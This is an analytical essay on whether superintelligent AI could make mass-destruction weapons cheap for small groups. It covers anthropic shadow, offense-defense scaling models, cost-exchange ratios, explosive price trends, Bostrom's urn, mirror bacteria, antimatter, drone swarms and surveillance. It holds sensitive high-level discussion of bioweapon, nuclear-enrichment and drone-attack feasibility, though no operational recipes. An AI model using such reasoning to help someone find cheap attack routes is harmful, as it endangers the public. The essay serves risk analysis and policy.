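Historical records have a further problem when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed this observation selection effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening during some past period, and that it would have wiped out humanity with probability *Q*. Among the possible worlds that still have people in them, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is:

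*P*(1 − *Q*) ÷ (1 − *PQ*)

Take 1,000 worlds with *P* at 50 percent and *Q* at 90 percent. The catastrophe strikes 500 worlds and leaves survivors in 50 of them. Together with the 500 worlds it missed, 550 still have people, and only 9 percent of those find the catastrophe in their history. If they took that as its probability, they would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error depends on how deadly the event is:

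| Chance that the catastrophe kills everyone | Share of surviving worlds that have had one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the last row, survivors find no such catastrophe in their past, however likely it was. The fact that nobody has ended the world with a weapon therefore does not show that weapons able to kill everyone are hard to make or unlikely to be used. Similarly, that no past discovery turned out to be a cheap way of destroying humanity is weak evidence that no future discovery will.

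How weak survival is as evidence of safety depends on a philosophical question. The calculation considers only worlds with survivors, so it takes the survival of the person asking as given. Someone who instead thinks they might never have existed can argue that they were more likely to exist if the risk was low, so their survival is still some evidence of safety.

The effect hardly matters for events that leave many survivors. The world wars, the Rwandan genocide and September 11 did not threaten to kill everyone who could count the dead, and a terrorist attack that killed 100,000 people would be in the record if it had happened. The effect also hardly matters for weapon prices or the dispute over the long peace, except where researchers extrapolate the tail of the distribution of war deaths to wars that would kill nearly everyone.

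The absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki is an intermediate case. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, though perhaps few able to study the statistics of war, so eighty years without one is evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been 5 percent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only 1.7 percent, which makes a risk that high hard to believe. The record cannot rule out a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would have left a 45 percent chance.

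## Whether defense gets cheaper as well

A cheaper weapon does not by itself put people in more danger. If the price of an attack falls by half while the price of stopping it falls by 90%, attackers are worse off. Defenders can spend on preventing attacks (guarding uranium), protecting against them (vaccines and interceptors) or recovering afterward (file backups).

### The cost-exchange ratio

During the Cold War, people arguing about missile defense compared the two sides' costs with the *cost-exchange ratio*:

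cost of stopping one more weapon ÷ cost of that weapon

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. An attacker who spends $50 million on 50 more missiles forces the defender to spend $500 million, 10 times as much. If interceptors cost only $100,000 each, the defender would need to spend just $5 million, a tenth as much as the attacker.

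Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could reverse the ratio in this way. His example of a reversal needs a hundredfold cut in cost, but he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

A rich defender can afford to spend much more than its attacker. Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptors that cost roughly $50,000 each at rockets that may cost $500. Israel accepts this ratio of about 100 to 1 because it has far more money than the groups firing the rockets, and because a rocket that hits a building does much more than $500 of damage. At the same ratio, a government could counter a militant group's $3 million of spending with $300 million. But if the group could strike any of a thousand places and each needed its own protection, the total would be $300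 billion. Prevention can be cheaper than protection because it deals with the attackers or their materials instead of every possible target.

Cheap defense can also help an aggressor. Pimpale mainly worries that a country with good interceptors could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left, which would undermine nuclear deterrence.

### What happens when both sides spend more

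*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

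Their model of an invasion can be illustrated with a city that has ten gates. At most 100 soldiers from each side can fight at a gate, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defenders don't know which gates will be attacked, so they spread out evenly. The attackers concentrate on as few gates as possible.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders per gate | Gates attacked | Attackers who get through |
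|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are always equal in size, but their growth first helps the attackers and later the defenders. While both armies are small, the attackers can overwhelm a thinly held gate. Once the defenders have 50 soldiers at every gate, the attackers can no longer do this. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether.

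This works only if the number of gates stays fixed. If the city with 500 defenders had five more gates, it would have only 33 soldiers at each, and about 167 attackers would get through. New technology often adds gates. Power stations, for example, needed no defense against hackers until they had computers. The model also assumes that both sides grow together, so we can learn little from it about a small group that finds one cheap method of attacking a society that spends a thousand times as much.

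### Cannon and fortresses

Medieval castles had high, fairly thin walls, which made them easy targets for the heavy guns of the 15th century. In 1449 and 1450, French armies with strong artillery retook dozens of fortified places in Normandy in little more than a year. Kings were the main beneficiaries, because few others could afford many siege guns. Dupuy's lethality index doesn't reflect this change because it measures harm to people, not damage to fortifications.

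Italian engineers responded with low, thick, earth-reinforced walls and angled bastions that let defenders fire along every stretch of wall. They were testing these designs by the late 15th century, and the new fortresses were common in Italy by about the 1530s, some 80 years after the Normandy campaign. Sieges again took months or years. Ostend, in present-day Belgium, held out from 1601 to 1604.

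The new walls made defense effective again, but they were extremely expensive. Siena spent so much on fortifications in the 1550s that it had too little left for soldiers, and it surrendered in 1555.

### Ballistic missiles and missile defense

Nobody could shoot down a V-2 in flight when Germany began firing them in 1944. Attackers still have the advantage with long-range nuclear missiles, although defenses against shorter-range missiles have become much better.

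Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that missile defense does not follow the pattern of the gates. Interceptors get in each other's way, so a defender probably cannot fill the sky with them. They use a model in which an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship and the defender shares *D* interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

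*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D* ÷ *A*)

If *P* is 80 percent and *Q* is 100 percent, equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker. An average of 20 missiles hit when each side fires 100, and 200 hit when each side fires 1,000.

The defender does even worse when it must stop nearly everything, as with nuclear warheads. To keep the expected number of hits below one, it needs 300 interceptors against 100 missiles (three per missile) but 5,000 against 1,000 (five per missile). At Pimpale's original prices, the defender's spending rises from 30 to 50 times the attacker's.

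The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in slightly more than half of tests. If the military fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, about as many as one MX missile carried. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads would be 63 percent. Decoys, or a fault common to all the interceptors, would reduce that chance.

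### Pathogens and vaccines

For most of history, people had little effective defense against disease. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The final campaign, which began in 1967, cost only about $300 million. Defense against disease has improved greatly, which is consistent with Grilo's finding that the rate of epidemic deaths has fallen steeply since 1500.

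The response to new diseases has also become faster. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorized vaccines 11 months later. Even so, the official death count had reached about 1.8 million by the end of that year. A fast vaccine is also not guaranteed, since HIV still has none more than 40 years after scientists identified the virus.

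A delay of a few months matters so much because epidemics grow exponentially. If 100 people were infected and the number doubled every week, there would be 1.6 million cases after 14 weeks and 6.7 billion after 26, ignoring immunity and any effort to slow the spread. A vaccine that took 11 months would come too late unless people had slowed the disease by other means.

These cases mostly concern natural diseases. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a May lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, considers diseases spread deliberately. Leigh treats extinction risk as a function of two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that it grows if the first outpaces the second. Dangerous capability includes easier pathogen design and cheaper DNA, while defensive capacity includes disease surveillance, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers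 can adapt quickly.

Leigh cites the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as evidence that biology is getting cheaper. Researchers made the virus from DNA they had ordered, for about $100,000 over six months. As with the laboratory-made poliovirus, that sum doesn't include the researchers' years of training. Leigh also cites a count of 33 biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one food poisoning attack in Oregon in 1984.

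Leigh concludes that a lack of ability has held bioterrorists back, since they tried repeatedly for decades. But there were only 33 attacks in 50 years, which could equally mean that few people want to attack this way. He also does not measure either stock, so his framework shows what to watch but not which side is ahead.

### Software flaws and patches

Attackers prize *zero days*, flaws that a program's makers and users do not yet know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine software with *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The expected number left for the attacker to use is:

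*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If there are ten flaws, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Better tools for finding flaws would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers might gain little even at first if both sides used similar tools, because the two sides would tend to find the same flaws.

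This matters for AI, which is quickly getting better at hacking. In the model, nobody adds new flaws, but real programmers add them all the time. Defenders would win in the long run only if they found most flaws faster than programmers added them.

Defenders have to install fixes as well as release them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited 15 weeks later. Many organizations had not installed the patch by then, so the attackers could still use the flaw.

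### Has the balance really been stable?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, takes a more reassuring view of history, based partly on a graph of war deaths per person that shows no clear long-run trend despite huge changes in technology. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear missiles made cities almost impossible to defend, yet deterrence may have helped keep war deaths low.

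The balance between offense and defense can be stable over centuries and still shift for long enough to do great harm. Engineers had worked out how to defend against cannon by the 1530s, but that was too late to help people who owned castles in 1450.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Defense could also improve because people have more money to spend on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In the model, technology sets the most that a society can consume. The society consumes a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety. The risk per year is proportional to:

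*A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, α is how strongly technology raises risk, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 2, risk doubles when technology doubles and people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, *x* falls to one-half, and risk is 2 × ¼, or half what it was.

People choose more safety as they get richer because extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution. In their simulation, which can be read as starting in 1949, risk is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely in the simulation is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage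 points because people spend less time in the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the inputs to produce today's risk and the date of the peak, so neither is a forecast.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. The argument depends on several assumptions:

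- Restraint must lower risk more strongly than technology raises it (β greater than α). Otherwise, people can stay safe only by cutting consumption toward zero.
- The value of extra consumption must fall fast enough as people get richer. If it falls too slowly, risk never declines enough, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.
- Safety has to keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up dangerous technology, but not the measures against it, reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.
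- The danger must come mainly from *having* a technology. If it comes from developing new ones, faster progress may raise or lower the total risk.
- Policy must be close to the best available, or at least become so eventually.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of risk, when technology is the more plausible source, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

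A bigger problem with applying the model to cheap weapons is that it assumes one planner controls everything. A rich society can decide to use a dangerous technology less, but it cannot make that decision for a terrorist group. Safety spending also has to reduce the risk. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy.

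Leigh gives several reasons to doubt that governments will spend enough on protection. Future generations cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Companies profit more from new abilities than from safeguards that also benefit their rivals. Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. Governments eradicated smallpox together despite all of these obstacles, so the obstacles make underspending likely but not inevitable.

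### The weakest defenders

Defense can improve on average while some people become less safe. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 5 percent chance of a serious cyberattack each year, for an average of 50 attacks. Better defensive tools then reduce the chance to 1 percent for 900 of them, while attackers' new tools raise it to 30 percent for the 100 that cannot afford the better defenses. The average falls to 39 attacks a year, but those 100 hospitals are six times as likely to be attacked as before.

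A patch can put computers that lack it at greater risk, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixes and then look for those computers. The weakest defenders can also endanger the rest. Once the NotPetya malware had entered a company through one vulnerable computer, it could use stolen passwords to reach others that had the patch. Infectious diseases work in a similar way, so smallpox remained a threat to rich countries until vaccinators reached the poorest ones.

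## Whether the trend extends to technology made by superintelligence

Nobody can examine weapons that superintelligence has yet to invent, so forecasts have to rely on past trends or on what physics and economics allow. The argument that such weapons will be much cheaper depends on several premises, and history supports some of them far better than others.

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI will do most of the thinking in research | Extended trends in AI ability and computing power |
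| Decades of research will then take years | A growth model, with no historical example |
| Some of the results will be weapons | History, since the last century's inventions included several |
| AI will replace the skill and labor that weapons need | Partly history, since machines have replaced other skills |
| Some new weapon will be within reach of a small group | Conjecture |
| Defense will not cancel the effect | Mixed history, and conjecture about the future |

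### A century of research in ten years

The fullest defense of the first two premises is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025 by Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Forethought estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

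Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, Forethought calculates that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce as much progress as a century at recent rates. It raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Forethought concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

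The weak point is the allowance for experiments. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job left at its old speed limits how much faster the whole job can go. If thinking takes 80 percent of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only five times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires that experiments and other delays take no more than 10 percent of the original time.

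Forethought accepts that drug trials and high-energy physics would lag, but expects faster progress elsewhere to make up for them. It also says AI could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually use robots to run more at once. Faster progress in one field can offset slower progress in another for technology as a whole, but not for a particular weapon. Every step in making a weapon has to succeed, so faster mathematics cannot make up for a slow laboratory test. Development should therefore speed up the most for software weapons, which depend least on physical tests.

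Forethought illustrates the acceleration by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first atomic test. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went to its uranium and plutonium plants, which cleverer physicists could not have built in weeks. Forethought's answer is a later stage, an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. At first, that stage would mainly help whoever owned the factories.

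### Which cost AI would lower

The weapons Forethought expects would affect different kinds of cost. If the world's industry grew a thousandfold, governments could build far larger nuclear arsenals, but a small group would be no closer to owning a bomb. Cheaper gene synthesis, or any other advance that reduced the expertise needed for biological weapons, could lower the minimum cost of acquiring them.

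In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and national security, separates weapons that are expensive mainly because they need expertise from those that need costly materials and factories. He expects AI to supply the missing expertise for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but thinks a nuclear program would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry.

For example, if expertise made up 90 percent of the cost of a $30 million weapons program and 20 percent of the cost of a $250 million one, free expertise would cut the first to $3 million but the second only to $200 million. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real weapons program.

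Choussat believes that better technical help would have made Aum Shinrikyo's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Three orders of magnitude would raise the death toll from 21 to 21,000. A well-executed attack could conceivably kill that many people, but the claim assumes that advice would have fixed Aum's poor execution as well as its ignorance. In the 2026 laboratory trial with novices, AI help did not clearly improve execution, but the trial used models from mid-2025, which are a poor guide to superintelligence.

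The accounts of two American rocket companies give some idea of how much automation could save on manufactured weapons. Pimpale reports that research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production and launches 31 to 51 percent. If AI cut the first two costs by nine-tenths and the third by half, total costs would fall 3.3-fold to 4.5-fold. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts therefore requires production and launch costs to fall by much more than half.

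He has a reasonable argument that it could. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few sales. But a militant group that adapts hobby drones already avoids most of that overhead, so automating this work would save it much less than it would save an air force.

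### Extending the price of explosives

The nearest thing to a long price series is AI Impacts' set of estimates for explosive energy. They run from $10,500 per ton for TNT in 1920 to $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for the arsenal that the United States planned in 2013. If the price fell at a steady rate, the time it took to halve was:

93 years × ln 2 ÷ ln(10,500 ÷ 400) ≈ 20 years

At that rate, another century of progress would cut the price about 34-fold, to $12 per ton. If AI made progress ten times faster, that would take a decade.

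The calculation depends on the last estimate, which AI Impacts calls very approximate. Without that estimate, the series ends in 1946 and shows the price rising. The start date and the unit matter just as much. The table uses AI Impacts' figures in 2014 dollars, and its last row measures destruction by the area that a one-ton TNT bomb would flatten.

| Comparison | Start | End | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
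| TNT in 1920 to planned arsenal in 2013 | $10,500 | $400 | Halves every 20 years |
| Ammonium nitrate in 1920 to planned arsenal | $5,600 | $400 | Halves every 24 years |
| Atomic bomb in 1946, average cost, to planned arsenal | $111,000 | $400 | Halves every 8 years |
| TNT in 1920 to atomic bomb in 1946, marginal cost | $10,500 | $16,800 | Doubles every 38 years |
| TNT in 1920 to atomic bomb in 1946, average cost | $10,500 | $111,000 | Doubles every 8 years |
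| TNT in 1920 to planned arsenal, by blast area | $10,500 | $14,700 | Doubles every 190 years |

The first and last rows compare the same weapons and the same dates, but the price falls by 96 percent per ton and rises by 40 percent per unit of area. The forecast also depends on which row is used, since a century at the third row's rate would take a price of $400 a ton to about 9 cents, and a century at the fourth row's rate would take it to about $2,400.

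The price of nuclear energy is also a poor guide to what a small group can afford. The cost for a state to build its first bombs seems to have fallen faster. The Manhattan Project cost about 70 times as much as President de Klerk's figure for South Africa's bomb program, which ended in 1989. That would mean the cost halved about every seven years. Extrapolating that trend to today looks badly wrong, because no private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb at any price. It would put the cost of a nuclear program at about $10 million in 2013 dollars, or a third of what Aum reportedly spent on chemical weapons. South Africa also saved money through its head start in knowledge and industry, and a country can make that saving only once.

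### Counting jumps

Advocates may reply that the danger comes from sudden discoveries that a smooth curve would miss, but the history of explosives has only one clear example, nuclear energy. Fusion might count as a second, though it came within a decade of fission bombs and depended on them, so how often such discoveries happen depends on how one counts.

Chemists worked on explosives from about the year 800 until 1945 and saw one jump. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in any given century is about 8 percent. Counting by research effort instead of calendar years gives a higher estimate, because people have done most of the research in history since 1925. One jump per century of modern research implies a 63 percent chance of at least one in the next such century. Counting by effort fits Forethought's argument better, since its "century in a decade" means a century of progress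 at recent rates.

Neither number is very reliable. With only one jump observed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.03 to 5.6 jumps per period, which puts the chance of another jump anywhere from 2.5 to 99.6 percent. Even if another jump were certain, it might not help small groups, because the one that happened produced a weapon only states could afford.

### Bostrom's urn

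Bostrom makes an argument that does not depend on a trend. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has drawn no black ball so far because of luck, not careful policy, and he points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

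The chance of drawing at least one black ball grows with the number of draws, just as the chance of an attack grows with the number of people able to carry one out. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball is about 1 percent after 100 draws and 63 percent after 10,000. AI that speeds up invention would bring the danger sooner, but it would not raise the danger per invention unless it also changed what people invented.

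Nobody knows *p*, and past safety is surprisingly weak evidence about it. Suppose that humanity has made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball. Someone who began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely should now expect a 50 percent chance of at least one in the next 1,000. Someone who began with a 50 percent chance that the urn had no black balls, and otherwise treated every value of *p* as equally likely, should expect a chance of about 1 in 2,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 even though they rest on the same history. Both also ignore the observation selection effect, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence.

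Nielsen calls the optimistic assumption the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to discover something that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if governments and institutions stay as they are. One argument for it is that an easy catastrophe would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that accidents produce very little of what is possible. For example, billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while somebody who understood water well could search directly for a dangerous one.

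He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one well-made spark could ignite the sands across the planet. The inhabitants could discover this danger only through better chemistry, not from their history. The example shows that a safe past doesn't rule out a vulnerable future, but it gives no reason to think that Earth is like that planet.

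Bostrom thinks the simple urn model needs amending. Inventions give some warning of what they will do, so he suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their color. He also imagines elastic bands tying some balls together, since one invention can bring others with it, and many people reaching in at once. Superintelligence might be very good at judging texture, that is, at predicting what a technology will do before it is invented. Its owners could then avoid the black balls, but someone looking for a weapon could use the same ability to find one.

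In a later summary of his views, Choussat says the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is likely correct and expects that enormous amounts of AI labor in basic science will quickly reveal many ways to make cheap, extremely destructive weapons. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### What physics allows

For explosives, at least, physics sets a firm limit on the energy released per kilogram. Converting matter entirely into energy would release about 90 billion megajoules per kilogram, roughly 1,100 times as much as fission. The increase from chemical to nuclear energy was far larger, so no explosive that stores its energy in matter could repeat that increase.

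Only antimatter would reach the limit, since it converts completely into energy when it meets ordinary matter. *AI and Cheap Weapons* lists antimatter bombs among the things superintelligence might make possible. Fission and fusion release energy already stored in atoms, so a bomb maker pays only for the material and the device. But antimatter hardly exists in nature, so someone would have to make it, using at least as much energy as it would later release.

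The price of electricity therefore sets a minimum cost for antimatter. At Nielsen's estimate of $50,000 per kiloton, antimatter from a perfectly efficient factory would cost about six times as much as the same energy from a B83 bomb. Real factories would be far less efficient. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has estimated that it could make no more than about a billionth of a gram a year, which would release as much energy as 43 grams of TNT.

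This limit applies to the unit cost, so it does much less to prevent a small attack. The electricity for a 10-kiloton antimatter bomb would cost only $500,000 in the perfect factory. Such a bomb is out of reach because of the waste, the machinery and the difficulty of storing antimatter, and an advocate can argue that superintelligence would reduce all three. Electricity could also become cheaper. At a tenth of today's price, a bomb from the perfect factory would have a lower unit cost than the B83, although nobody has shown how to build anything close to such a factory.

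### Weapons that copy themselves

If a weapon could copy itself, the harm from an attack would no longer depend on what the attack cost. The attacker would pay for the first copy, and the rest would be made with material and energy from the environment.

Germs already copy themselves, so self-copying weapons have a natural precedent. It is still conjecture that a small group could design a germ much worse than natural ones, or a machine that copies itself without relying on biology. Forethought discusses atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. It argues that some version must be possible because living cells already build proteins that way, and that engineers could in theory make replicators with no natural predators.

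Chemists have disputed this. Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a robot arm could never place atoms one at a time, because its fingers would be too thick to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea, replied that he had proposed no such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. Those examples show that molecular machines can exist, but not that someone could build them from other materials and have them survive outdoors. Drexler later argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, because a fixed factory would do the job more easily.

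Mirror bacteria are closer to existing science. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, so immune systems might fail to recognize them. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, K. P. Adamala and colleagues warned that nobody should create them, and judged that the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away and would require major investment. If research went ten times as fast, a decade of work would take a year, although living cells would not grow any faster. Choussat expects AI with superhuman skill in biology to take over the difficult steps. He concedes that such a weapon would be useless to most people because it could kill its makers too. The danger would come mainly from people who did not care about that risk or did not understand it.

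### Materials, testing, delivery and detection

An attacker with a brilliant design still has physical work to do, which may stop the entry price from falling below a certain level. Nuclear material is the best example. But Choussat's claim that enrichment has an "irreducible" cost describes current methods more than physical limits, and superintelligence might find a better method. Bostrom singles out laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, as something researchers should not pursue, because any method that used less energy or a smaller plant would remove an important barrier.

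Testing would also be hard for a lone attacker, but good enough simulation could reduce the need for it. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design first, because physicists were confident it would work. Such confidence is harder to justify for a disease, because its spread depends on people's behavior and immunity.

Delivery can also cost more than the weapon. According to *Hidden Costs* (2025), a report from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the nine nuclear-armed states spent $100.2 billion on their arsenals in 2024. That is about $8 million for each of their roughly 12,000 warheads, not much less than each B83 cost to develop and build. Even if AI made warheads free, states would therefore still have to pay much of the cost of an arsenal. However, a group planning one attack would not need a permanent arsenal and could avoid most of these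 costs.

Several limits can act together on the smallest drones. Choussat estimates that a standard 20-foot shipping container could hold more than 20 million armed drones the size of a bumblebee. He argues that such drones must be possible because bumblebees fly and navigate. But bumblebees run on sugar, which stores about 17 megajoules per kilogram in Grace's list of energy sources, while a lithium-ion battery stores less than 1. Even though muscles waste most of that energy, a battery-powered drone would have a much shorter range than a bumblebee. Cost is another limit. If each drone cost $5, about a hundredth of the price of a small battlefield drone today, 20 million would cost $100 million. A state could easily afford that, and a group with $1 million could still buy 200,000.

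A secret program must also avoid detection. Large plants, unusual purchases and recruits who talk have exposed many programs. AI could let an attacker work with fewer people and smaller facilities, but it could also let a government search purchases, satellite images and messages much more thoroughly.

### If a few actors have it, or many

The risk also depends on who controls the AI. In a comment on *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat expects dangerous abilities to spread mainly because training gets cheaper, and less because companies choose to release their models. By his argument, these abilities would spread to militant groups and eventually to individuals.

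Pimpale considers the opposite case, in which one country has a large lead. He thinks only the United States or China could use such a lead to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate, and estimates preparing would take two to five years. The plan would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, so it would stay far beyond a small group's budget even if hardware became ten times cheaper. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and might cut the deaths in such an attack from millions to tens of thousands. Destroying a rival's weapons would become cheaper and kill fewer people, but leaders might then be more willing to order an attack.

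Restricting access is therefore not automatically safe. Five holders who each had a 1 percent chance of using such weapons in a given year would be as dangerous as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. (These figures are invented, and they assume independent decisions and equally destructive weapons.)

Kevin Kelly believes that large projects meet resistance from the people they need, and concentrated control could also remove that resistance. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders or rebel, whereas an automated army loyal to one person would do neither. The number of deaths per killer could then keep rising even if the weapons were ordinary.

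Still, the number of people with access matters greatly when a single attack could be catastrophic. Bostrom thinks halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily made weapons by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. The reduction is small because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how few such people it would take to destroy civilization. If the uncertainty covers five powers of ten, halving the number shifts it by only 0.3 powers of ten, or 6 percent of the range. By the same reasoning, limiting access to one person in a thousand would shift the number by three powers of ten and cut the risk by about 60 percent.

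### Cheaper defense and surveillance

Superintelligence would also help defenders. Forethought mentions ultraviolet lamps that kill germs indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases. AI could make all of these cheaper to design and produce. The skeptic's best reply to the whole argument is that if AI speeds up every kind of research, there is no obvious reason for the balance between attack and defense to shift toward attack.

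Advocates can answer that invention would speed up more than adoption. That would favor attackers, who need only one working weapon, over defenders, who may need to install equipment in millions of buildings to protect against disease. Officials would also have less time to act. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's changes while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. It expects the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, though it does not claim that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

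The order in which inventions arrive may therefore matter more than their pace. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that a vaccine platform, for example, is ready before the tools for making new diseases. Superintelligence would make this easier for a developer who chose to work on protection first, but a rival could still choose to work on dangerous technologies first.

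When no physical defense exists, governments might monitor people instead. Bostrom describes an extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behavior. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. For today's population, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, about 11 times what the nuclear-armed states spent on their arsenals in 2024. Better AI would lower the cost by replacing the officers.

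Such a system might prevent mass destruction even if the weapons cost almost nothing. It would have to work in every country, including those whose governments wanted the weapons. Forethought warns that the same surveillance could let an authoritarian government find its opponents and stay in power for an extremely long time.
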